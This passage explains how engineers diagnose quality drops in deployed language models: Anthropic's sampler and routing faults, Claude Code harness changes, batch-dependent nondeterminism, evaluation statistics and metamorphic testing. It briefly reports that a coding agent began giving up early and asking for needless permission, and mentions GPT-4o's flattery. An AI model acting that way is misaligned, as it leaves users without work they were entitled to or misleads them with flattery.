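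A fault in a small percentage of requests can affect a large share of users. If 0.8% of requests go wrong at random, someone who sends 50 of them has a chance of 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%, of meeting the fault at least once. Anthropic reports that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. These errors clustered by user because the routing was "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to a wrong server, the same user's follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some people therefore had trouble for a whole session while others using the same model on the same day saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's public notice in early September, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, mentioned only "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That was accurate for most of August but gave readers little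 idea of what happened in the last days of the month.

A second fault corrupted the output. On 25 August Anthropic deployed a wrong configuration to its TPU servers, and a feature meant to speed them up occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the text. An English answer might contain a Thai greeting, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted until 28 August in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and until 2 September in Sonnet 4. It was the easiest of the three to recognise, because a Thai word in an English sentence is almost always wrong, whatever the question was. Anthropic could therefore write a test oracle for it, and has added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

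### How the sampler lost the likeliest word

The remaining fault was in the sampler. To choose each token, Claude's sampler ranks the candidates by probability, keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws one of these at random. This procedure, called top-p sampling, excludes the thousands of absurd tokens at the bottom of the list. The ranking is awkward on TPUs because Anthropic has to spread each model over tens of chips, which must exchange data to sort the probabilities.

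In December 2024 Anthropic discovered that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of token, and at zero the sampler should always take the most likely one. The cause was a mismatch in rounding. Claude computes its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, in a format that holds between two and three significant decimal digits. The part of the TPU that processes them is built for 32-bit numbers, so the compiler, XLA, converts some steps to 32 bits to make them run faster. Some steps therefore used more coarsely rounded probabilities than others and could identify a different token as the most likely.

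For example, suppose one step finds that the highest probability is 0.9000, and the next step keeps every token whose probability is at least that high. If the second step reads the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, it rounds the top token's probability to 0.8984, the nearest value the format can hold. Since 0.8984 is less than 0.9000, the second step drops the token, even though both numbers represent that token's probability.

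Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for the case they had seen. In August 2025 they traced the rounding mismatch to a compiler setting that was working as designed. On 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates), they deployed a rewrite of the sampling code that dealt with the mismatch directly. They believed this had removed the root cause, so they took out the workaround.

This exposed a deeper fault that the December workaround had been hiding by accident. To save time, the sampler used an operation called approximate top-k instead of sorting the whole vocabulary. This operation quickly finds the k most likely tokens but can make mistakes among the least likely of them. Those mistakes should do no harm, because the sampler rarely draws such tokens. But for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together), the compiled operation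 sometimes returned completely wrong results. The most likely token could then be missing.

Suppose the baker asks Claude to write to her supplier, and the letter has got as far as "Please send 20 kilos of". The model gives "flour" a probability of 0.90, "sugar" 0.06 and "salt" 0.04. If the sampler loses "flour", the other two add up to only 0.10, and it scales them up so that they add up to 1:

sugar: 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.60

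salt: 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40

The word "sugar" should appear in about one letter in seventeen, but it now has a 60% chance of being chosen, and the right word has no chance. At temperature zero, the model would write "sugar" in every letter. The weights are not at fault, because they give the right word a 90% probability.

The fault was hard to pin down. Anthropic reports that it came and went with unrelated things, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next. Engineers confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the change there on 4 September. They rolled it back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. They never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there too as a precaution. The sampler now uses an exact top-k operation,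 which the engineers found was no longer as slow as it once was.

Anthropic's usual checks had missed all three faults. Its evaluations did not detect the decline that users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because random variation in the results could hide a small drop. Privacy rules restricted engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change in load balancing. The company denied that it ever lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders cannot verify that, but the three faults do explain the contradictory reports, because they produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms.

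Such a search does not always find a clear cause. In autumn 2025 OpenAI received similar complaints about Codex, its own coding agent, and assigned a group of engineers to spend a week solely on proposing and testing causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that they found no single large problem, but did find a fault in constrained sampling, a technique that keeps a model's output to a required format. The fault produced token sequences unlike those the model had trained on, and some answers switched language mid-sentence. The team estimated that this affected under 0.25% of sessions.

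Some of OpenAI's older hardware also gave slightly worse results, and the team withdrew it. Compaction, in which the harness summarises a long conversation and starts again from the summary, caused another small decline. Results got worse with each compaction in a session, and more sessions were using it. The team also compared the exact tokens that the model had received over several months, and found that two extra newline characters had appeared around the description of its tools. Further analysis showed no effect on performance, although the change had looked like a promising lead.

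### Three changes to Claude Code

The harness affects the result more when a model works as an agent, because it controls what the model reads at every step. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traced another month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The models had not changed, and customers who called them directly, without Anthropic's harness, were unaffected.

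The earliest change was deliberate. Claude Code lets users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning before it acts. At the high setting, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen, so on 4 March Anthropic made medium the default. In its tests, medium had given slightly worse results and much shorter waits for most tasks. Users soon said that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic had measured the loss in quality correctly enough but had misjudged how much users would mind. It made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed what it now calls "the wrong tradeoff".

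The change of 26 March did contain a coding fault. The harness keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history, so that on later turns the model has both its edits and the reasons for them. The servers cache a processed copy of this history to avoid processing all of it on every turn, and delete the copy after a period of inactivity. When a user comes back after an hour, the model must therefore process the whole history again, which counts against the user's allowance. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports an extreme case given by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which the first message after such a break in a 900,000-token session would use up a significant part of that allowance.

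Anthropic wanted to make that first message cheaper. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness was supposed to remove the older reasoning once, keep the latest block, and let the reasoning build up again. Instead it removed the older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Suppose a session contains five blocks of reasoning before a lunch break, and each later turn adds one.

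| Turn after the break | Blocks the model should have received | Blocks it received |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 |
| Second | 5, 6 | 6 |
| Third | 5, 6, 7 | 7 |
| Fourth | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 8 |

For example, the model might decide in block 6 to keep an old function because the payroll program still calls it. Two turns later, the history shows that the model left the function alone but not why, so it may delete the function as clutter. Users reported this kind of forgetfulness, along with repetition and odd choices of tools. The problem was worse for those who sent a message while the model was using a tool, because the message counted as a new turn and deleted the reasoning for the current task. Anthropic believes the fault also explains why people were reaching their usage limits too soon, a complaint that had seemed unrelated. Each time reasoning was removed, the history no longer matched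 the cached copy, so the servers had to process it again.

The faulty code had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. To catch the fault, a test would have had to leave a session idle for over an hour and then continue it for several turns. Two unrelated experiments also made the fault harder to find. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the version that customers had. The engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

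Six days later, as it prepared to release Opus 4.7, which tends to be wordy, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The new line asked for no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions. When complaints continued, engineers removed lines from the system prompt to measure their effects, using a broader set of evaluations. On one evaluation, the length limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

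Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems, so the prompt's limit on words probably impaired the model's problem-solving as well as changing its style. The evidence for the size of the effect is thin. Anthropic published one figure from one evaluation, without the number of tasks or a margin of error, and attributed the damage to this limit in combination with other changes to the prompt.

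### Why it looked like one decline

The dates help to explain why nobody could make sense of the complaints at the time.

| Change | In force | Most likely to notice | Symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April | People who left the setting alone | Less intelligent answers |
| Reasoning dropped on every turn | 26 March to 10 April | People who resumed a session after an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, limits reached early |
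| Length limit | 16 to 20 April | People with demanding coding tasks | Weaker code |

On 1 April, two programmers in the same office could both have been right to complain about Claude Code, one that it was shallow and the other that it kept forgetting things, but the two problems had different causes. A week later, only the first problem had gone. Anyone who had blamed both on the lower effort setting would have seen complaints continue after 7 April and rejected a correct explanation of the first. Enam describes this difficulty, in which one fault hides the benefit of fixing another. The length limit did not overlap with the other two changes, but it was introduced before complaints about them had subsided. To someone reading a forum, the three problems looked like one general decline.

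Outsiders could document the symptoms but had little chance of finding the causes. Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip maker AMD, analysed logs of more than 6,800 Claude Code sessions, with nearly 235,000 tool calls. She found that the agent had moved from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she tied the decline to a February update that hid the model's reasoning from users. Anthropic replied that the update affected only the display. In her logs, the number of times the agent gave up early or asked for needless permission rose from zero in early March to about ten a day, which fits the change in default effort. But she dated the overall decline to around February, before any of the three changes Anthropic has described, and the postmortem does not account for a decline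 that early.

Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code, and that it will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt. It also promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. Some customers were not reassured, and Fortune (2026) quotes complaints that the company had "gaslit" them.

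### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A user who suspects that a model has got worse might run an old prompt again and compare the answers. With ordinary settings, the answers will differ because the sampler draws at random. They can still differ with the temperature set to zero, even when nobody has changed the model, the prompt or the software, although that setting should remove the randomness and people commonly assume that it does.

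Computers store fractions as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order in which a computer adds numbers can change the total. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 1000, 4 and 4 from left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Thinking Machines Lab, gives an example in which adding eight numbers with a true sum of zero in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different totals.

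A graphics processor has many cores running at once. If each core adds its part to a total as soon as it finishes, the order of addition depends on which core is quickest. According to the post, the calculations that turn a prompt into an answer hardly ever add numbers this way, so the order does not explain a language model's varying answers, although many engineers had thought it did. When a graphics processor multiplies the same two large tables of numbers a thousand times, every result is the same to the last bit.

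The result can change with the number of other people using the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests as one batch. The kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip, divide up the work in whichever way is fastest for a batch of that size. A large batch has enough work for each core to compute a whole sum. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a kernel may split one sum between several cores and add the parts at the end. In the three-digit example, one core working alone gets 1000. If one core takes the 1000 and another adds the two 4s, they get 1010. The order of addition therefore depends on the load on the server, which a user can neither see nor control.

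*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that results were identical to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the division of the model between chips all stayed the same. Changing the batch size could alter them, though some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results.

Most rounding differences are far too small to affect the answer, but when the two most probable tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in either probability can reverse their order. Everything the model writes afterwards depends on the token it chose, so the two answers diverge.

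Thinking Machines Lab measured how often this happens by asking Qwen3-235B, a large openly published model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, where the text gives Feynman's birthplace, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are correct. Later near-ties between possible next tokens split the answers further.

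A model's text can vary without its quality varying. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran two openly published models on the 1,319 school-level maths problems in GSM8K, a standard test, at temperature zero and under three levels of server load. The table shows the results with the ordinary settings of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

| | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-70B |
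|---|---|---|
| Problems on which the text changed with the load | 790 | 484 |
| Problems on which the final answer changed | 33 | 16 |
| Lowest and highest accuracy | 93.71% and 94.01% | 94.62% and 94.92% |

The load changed the wording of more than half of Qwen's solutions and the final answer to 2.5% of the problems, but Qwen's accuracy moved by only 0.3 percentage points because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. This is noise, unlike the faults at Anthropic, which pushed quality in one direction, but it still makes debugging harder. A programmer who reruns one failed prompt and gets a right answer cannot be sure whether she fixed something or the server was just less busy. The effect is not confined to temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities themselves, which may affect a model's performance at higher temperatures too.

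### The remedy and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to make the kernels "batch-invariant", so that they add the numbers for each request in the same order however many other requests are in the batch. For most operations this means always dividing up the work the same way, even when another way would be faster. The hardest case is attention, the operation that relates each new token to the earlier text. When the text is long and there are few requests, the kernel has to split this work to keep the chip busy. Ordinary software calculates how many parts it needs and divides the text evenly, for instance 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The lab fixed the size of the parts instead, so that 1,000 tokens always make three parts of 256 and one of 232.

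With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but the kernels were slower. In a separate test with a much smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary settings of vLLM, another widely used program for running models, and 55 seconds with the new kernels. An improved version of the attention kernel reduced this to 42 seconds.

SGLang and vLLM have both adopted the idea as an option that users must switch on. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version within weeks and reported an average slowdown of 34%. In one test, 50 trials produced up to 18 different outputs in normal mode and one in the new mode. The developers recommended the mode mainly for debugging and for experiments that others need to repeat. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as a beta feature.

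The slowdown from batch-invariant kernels has been hard to accept for busy public services. *LLM-42* (2026) tested a server that was handling eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. The whole batch had to go through the slower kernels, and the server's total output fell by 56%. The paper suggests that this slowdown is why people have used the method mostly for debugging and verification. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, nevertheless built batch-invariant kernels into both training and serving for its V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the added overhead in attention as negligible and says that repeatable training makes sudden jumps in the loss easier to trace, but it gives no speed comparison.

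Newer methods are designed to keep the fast kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads the batches and *BlockLock* (2026) holds them to a fixed shape, so that the kernels' order of addition stays the same. Detent, a system by Xin and colleagues, still lets the software select between fast kernels but fixes the few values through which batch size could affect the selection.

| Measured by | Method | Cost compared with ordinary settings |
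|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Its own kernels in vLLM | 112% more time, later 62% |
| LMSYS | SGLang's option | 34% more time on average |
| *BlockLock* | vLLM's option | More than twice the time |
| *BlockLock* | Fixed batch shape | 5.4% to 6.9% more time |
| Xin and colleagues | SGLang's option | 1.6 to 6.3 times the time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | vLLM's option | 2.8 to 10.3 times the time per token |
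| Xin and colleagues | Detent | 1.01 to 1.22 times the time per token |

These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, and the best ones come from the people who built the method. The two estimates for SGLang differ at least partly because LMSYS timed a small model on one chip, whereas Xin and colleagues used larger models on four chips and included loads so heavy that the slower software kept falling further behind. When they gave each program a load it could handle, the existing options took at most 2.3 times as long as Detent in the cases they report. Detent's speed also depends on tuning it to the expected traffic. One test took more than four times as long with settings meant for another kind of traffic.

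Repeatable arithmetic has another use, in training. During reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates the weights. If they round differently, the second calculates with slightly different probabilities from those that produced the answers. In a run by Thinking Machines Lab the reward collapsed partway through training, and it stayed stable once the two programs agreed to the last bit. (A statistical correction for the mismatch also worked.)

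A discrepancy in the serving software that is harmless in any one answer can damage the model's weights during training. Xin and colleagues trained a small model with a recipe already known to collapse. With ordinary software, its score on a 2024 maths competition fell from 29.2% to 8.5%, but training remained stable when the arithmetic matched between training and inference. The vLLM developers reported in *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* that their matching version ran 2.4 times slower, while Xin and colleagues' version took 18% more time per token.

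Batch-invariant kernels guarantee identical answers only while the hardware and the rest of the software stay the same. Another type of chip or another software version may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the result. A provider that runs one model on several kinds of hardware, as Anthropic does, could make the answers consistent on each kind and still give a user different answers to the same prompt on different days.

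## Detecting and reproducing a failure

Ordinary software often crashes or writes an error to a log when it breaks. But when a learned spam filter misfiles an invoice from the baker's supplier, it returns a valid label in the usual time, and the servers show nothing unusual. This is a silent failure, a wrong output that raises no error or warning. Someone has to notice it, and the baker may not, because she doesn't know the invoice was sent.

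### How teams find out

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 people who work with machine-learning systems at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Each group described real incidents and how they were discovered. Six of the seven groups tracked summary figures on their models' predictions, such as the share of cases a model marked as positive. One team expected that share to stay near 5%, so it would treat a jump to 20% as a sign that something was wrong with the model or that the population had changed.

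These figures are easy to collect because they don't require knowing the right answers, but they are only indirect evidence of a failure. If a spam filter begins to reject genuine invoices and lets through an equal number of fraudulent ones, the share of emails it marks as spam stays the same. The share can also change when nothing is wrong with the filter, perhaps because fraudsters are busier before Christmas. Participants could easily see that a figure had changed but found it hard to tell whether the change mattered. One team reduced its false alarms by reacting only when several signals changed together, such as when an input had more missing values and the predictions also shifted.

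Teams prefer to compare predictions with actual outcomes. Those can take time to learn, and sometimes the system's own action prevents anyone from learning them. If the filter sends the invoice to the spam folder and the baker never looks there, nobody will label the message as wanted. Teams in two of the groups got round this by not acting on the model's predictions in a small share of cases. An email service could do the same by delivering one in a thousand of the messages its filter rejects and checking whether people reply to them. For other teams, regulation or business risk ruled out not acting on predictions.

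Colleagues therefore detect many of the failures. In five groups, knowledge of what a correct output looked like was at least partly informal, and one participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." This can be slow. One team took a few months to notice that a filtering step had excluded a quarter of its data.

*Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems* (Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 30 software engineers, data scientists and other practitioners. Respondents chose their five main problems with models in production, and silent failure was the most common choice (19 respondents). They most often discovered that a model was not working properly through user feedback (19 respondents), ahead of monitoring tools (16) and system crashes (7).

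Both samples are small and non-random. Abdelkader and colleagues recruited through their contacts, online forums and mailing lists, and 52 of the 85 people who agreed to take part did not finish. The survey also asked for opinions on the researchers' proposal for dealing with silent failures, and this may have attracted people who already worried about such failures. The figures are therefore not a reliable estimate of how common these problems are across the industry, but both studies found that teams rely heavily on users or colleagues to notice failures.

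Many companies sell monitoring tools, but there is little public evidence of how well the tools work. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers, tool websites and other sources. Of the 78 that presented a method or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests on stored data or in controlled conditions, and only nine reported tests in live production. Of the 45 without a formal evaluation, 42 were non-academic sources, mostly tool websites, so the count partly reflects what companies choose to publish there and does not show that the tools fail. The review also found no source that covered the whole system, including data preparation, the model, any agent, the servers and the business that uses the output.

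### Why evaluations miss real drops

A developer can look for failures before users meet them by running an evaluation on each new version. But the score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the evaluation, so a small drop is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose the old version of a model succeeds on 80% of all the tasks that users might give it, and the new version on 77%. The developer tests each version on its own random sample of n tasks. She wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the 5% significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the drop when it is real (80% power). The usual approximation, which *evalci* (2026) builds into a software library for comparing language models, is

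n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The square of their sum is about 7.85, so

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

She needs that many independent tasks for each version. With 500 tasks for each, she would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the drop.

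A drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks, so a fault that affects few requests hardly shows in the average. In August 2025 Anthropic at first misrouted about 0.8% of requests to one of its models. Suppose a fault affects that share of requests and cuts their success rate from 80% to 60%. The average falls by 0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points, to 79.84%, and

n = 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.161) / 0.0016² ≈ 980,000

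The developer now needs about a million tasks for each version, even though the affected requests fail twice as often as before.

She needs far fewer requests if she can tell which ones the fault affected. For example, if she suspects the servers and the logs record which one handled each request, she can compare the affected requests with the rest. The difference is then 20 percentage points instead of 0.16, so about 80 requests of each kind are enough. Because the fault affects 0.8% of requests, she would find 80 affected ones among about 10,000.

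Running both versions on the same tasks also helps. With separate samples, one version may happen to get more of the hard tasks. When the tasks are shared, only those on which the versions disagree help to show which is better.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 735 | 65 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 165 |

The old version gets 800 tasks right and the new one 770. They disagree on 100 tasks, and the old version is right on 65 of those. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either version, and the chance of at least 65 favouring the old one would be about 0.2%. Treating the scores as two separate samples would put the chance of so large a drop at about 5%, which is much weaker evidence. At this rate of disagreement, the developer needs about 860 shared tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this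 size, compared with 2,900 tasks for each version if the samples are separate.

The statistician McNemar introduced this kind of test in 1947. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to language models. The researchers ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on 25,282 questions with identical settings. The score changed on 1.3% of the questions, but the changes went both ways and accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. They then ran part of the model's arithmetic in a coarser number format, and accuracy fell by 0.79 points. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of a result this lopsided would be about 1 in 59,000, according to their test.

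With a larger model, the same change lowered the score by 0.29 points over about 20,000 questions. Kübler and colleagues also count this as a real drop, but the evidence is weaker. Only two of their three ways of combining the benchmark results crossed the 5% threshold. Their rule accepts a drop if any one of the three does, so the false alarm rate can exceed 5%.

Pairing helps less when a fault is rare, because some scores change even without the fault. If 1.3% of them do, the developer needs about 45,000 shared tasks to detect the drop of 0.16 points. That is far fewer than a million, but still more than the benchmarks combined by Kübler and colleagues contain. The evaluation's requests would also have to go through the same faulty servers as the users' requests.

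These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, but many evaluations contain groups of related questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the margin of error tripled, so the test gave about as much information as 1,000 independent questions. The simulations in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) produced margins 1.4 to 2.1 times as wide, depending on how closely the questions in a group were related.

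A developer with few test questions can ask each one several times to average out the randomness in the model's answers. In an example by Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Further repetition adds little, so the developer needs new questions to detect smaller differences. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce the randomness, because this changes the model's behaviour and can make scores vary more from question to question.

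Small tests can leave even large effects in doubt. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) reports experiments with 36 programming tasks, in which one model scored 27.6 points higher after a change of wording. The comparison could reliably detect only effects of at least 34.9 points, so the researchers could neither confirm the improvement nor rule it out. Even a large evaluation will miss a failure if it measures the wrong thing. Maths and coding tasks, however many, would not have exposed GPT-4o's flattery.

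### Testing without an answer key

An evaluation requires a test oracle to mark each output right or wrong, but often nobody knows the right answer. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by making a change to the input that should either leave the output unchanged or alter it in a known way, then checking whether the output matches that expectation.

Suppose the email service adds a feature in which a language model reads an invoice and gives the total due. A tester has thousands of invoices, but nobody has worked out the correct totals. She gives the model an invoice for flour and salt, and it answers £36. Then she doubles every quantity, leaves the prices alone and asks again. The total should double to £72, but the model answers £68. At least one answer must be wrong, and she has found this out without adding up the invoice. (It was for 20 kilos of flour at £1.50 and 5 kilos of salt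 at 80p, so the right totals were £34 and £68, and the first answer was the wrong one.)

A model can pass this test and still be wrong. If it overlooked the salt both times, it would answer £30 and £60, and the second answer would still be double the first. Deleting the salt from the invoice would expose the fault, because the total should fall but the model would still answer £30. The same method can reveal shortcuts. Moving a cow from a field to a beach should not change its label, but a classifier that relied on the background would change it.

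Sampling makes the results harder to interpret. A language model that gives "spam" a probability of 0.55 and "wanted" 0.45 will label two identical copies of a message differently about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495). The tester therefore has to run both the original and the altered message many times and compare how often each label appears.

In differential testing, the tester gives the same input to two systems that should agree and investigates where they differ. Kübler and colleagues did this with Llama-3.3 70B and a compressed version that stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. When run in a program called vLLM, the original answered 57.15% of the questions correctly and the compressed version only 17.70%. Either the compression had ruined the weights or vLLM was running them incorrectly. The researchers then ran the same compressed weights in another program, transformers,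 and the drop was much smaller. Ruined weights should have scored badly in both programs, so this pointed to a bug in vLLM, though a spot check like this isn't proof.

Comparing two systems does not show which one is wrong when they disagree, and both may be wrong even when they agree. For example, two spam filters trained on the same old mail might both reject a legitimate invoice. Some disagreement is normal. When Kübler and colleagues ran the smaller, uncompressed Llama model in a different program, on different chips, or on one chip instead of eight, between 2.4% and 2.8% of the scores changed, with no significant loss of accuracy.

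### Rewording the prompt

An obvious metamorphic test for a language model is to reword a question without changing its meaning and check that the answer stays the same. Researchers call a model prompt-sensitive when small changes in wording or format alter its output, and *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) includes changes as slight as punctuation and capital letters.

The most dramatic measurements of how prompt wording affects scores are old. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study of 20 models on 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million test items, in which paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' scores and ranking. In another experiment, Llama-2-70B-chat, a model from 2023, scored 9.38% with the worst prompt and 45 percentage points more with the best.

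Some of this apparent sensitivity comes from the way researchers mark the answers. If a question asks how much flour the baker ordered, and the answer key has "20 kilos", a model might write "20 kilos" in response to one prompt and "20 kg" in response to another. A marking program that requires an exact match will reject the second answer, so the model will seem sensitive to wording although both answers are correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They attribute much of the sensitivity to exact-match marking and to scoring based on the probabilities a model assigns to preset answers. They conclude that modern models are less sensitive to prompt wording than researchers had believed.

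*ReasonIF* (2025) also found, in a narrower check, that changing the prompt made no significant difference to how well three reasoning models followed instructions about how to write out their reasoning. By contrast, Shaib and colleagues found that GPT-4o was much less accurate on unfamiliar sentence patterns, though their way of sorting the patterns exaggerated the drop. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) still describes language models as extremely sensitive to small changes, but only when reviewing earlier research.

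*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 prompt variants and found that high-scoring prompts also tended to give more consistent results. Precise technical terms and explicit instructions accounted for the difference. In the best case, an automatic tool that rewrote prompts along these lines reduced the variance in performance on code generation by 40.7%, which suggests that wording still affected how consistent the results were.

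The 2025 models were probably less sensitive to rewording than the figures for Llama-2 suggest, since faulty marking accounts for part of the older gaps. It is not yet known whether the 2026 models are less sensitive still. To find out, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same reworded questions and mark the answers by meaning. Until then, an engineer investigating a complaint should use the user's exact words, because a tidier version of the prompt may not produce the failure.

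### Seeing the failure again

Engineers try to reproduce a reported failure so that they can study it and later check that a repair has worked. With a language model, even running the exact prompt again may not reproduce the failure. If a prompt fails on 2% of tries, an engineer who runs it once will almost certainly get a good answer. She needs about 150 tries for a 95% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). She needs about 150 more after a repair, because a few good answers in a row would be likely even if the repair had done nothing. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice of tokens, but the answer can still vary with the load on the server.

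The prompt is also only part of the model's input. Suppose the baker complains that her AI assistant ordered 200 kilos of flour when she asked it to "order the usual". The engineer types the same words into a new session, and the assistant asks how much flour to order. In the baker's session, the model had also received a system prompt, a long conversation and a note in its memory about last year's Christmas order. An agent's input may include files, search results and the output of other programs, all of which can change by the next day. The harness may also have removed part of the input, as Claude Code did when it dropped the model's earlier reasoning. The baker sees none of this, so she cannot include it in her complaint.

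By the time the engineer investigates, the model may have changed. Anyone who tried to reproduce one of GPT-4o's flattering answers a week after the April 2025 update was using a different model with the same name. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 19 of the 30 respondents listed model versioning among their main difficulties in building models into software. Some teams record versions but do not connect them with failures. In focus groups held by Leest and colleagues, one participant said their team tracked every configuration change but did not automatically match those changes with sudden shifts in the model's output.

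A complete record of each request would remove many of these obstacles. It would contain everything the model received, the versions of the model and harness, the sampling settings and the result of every tool call. But it would also contain the baker's correspondence, prices and bank details, so a company may limit its own engineers' access to it, as Anthropic did. Naveed and colleagues reviewed ten sources that reported privacy and data governance as an obstacle to monitoring, but only six that offered even a partial remedy.

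An engineer can ask the baker for permission to see the conversation, or work from a copy in which invented details replace the private ones. The copy protects the baker's privacy but may no longer reproduce the failure. For instance, if the supplier's name contained a glitch token, replacing the name with "Supplier A" would make the failure disappear.

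## Tracing a behaviour to its cause

Once an engineer can reproduce a failure, she can test a suspected cause by removing it and checking whether the failure goes away. Anthropic's engineers did this with lines of Claude Code's system prompt, which they could delete without changing the model. If the suspected cause is a reward signal or a batch of training examples, she has to retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model to test every suspicion is too expensive, so developers usually begin with less direct evidence.

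### The goblins in ChatGPT

From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to the training for one optional personality. No evaluation score had collapsed and no training measure had jumped, so nothing pointed to a particular change. In November 2025 users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the model mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included in the check.

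Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52%. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming at the time. It did not publish the underlying rate, so the 175% could be a rise from 4 answers in a thousand to 11, or from 4 in a million to 11. The rise also does not show that the model had changed, because goblins would have become more common if more people had begun to use ChatGPT for fantasy games that month. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such habits, raw frequency is not enough to identify a tic, and the test is whether a word is overrepresented compared with similar text.

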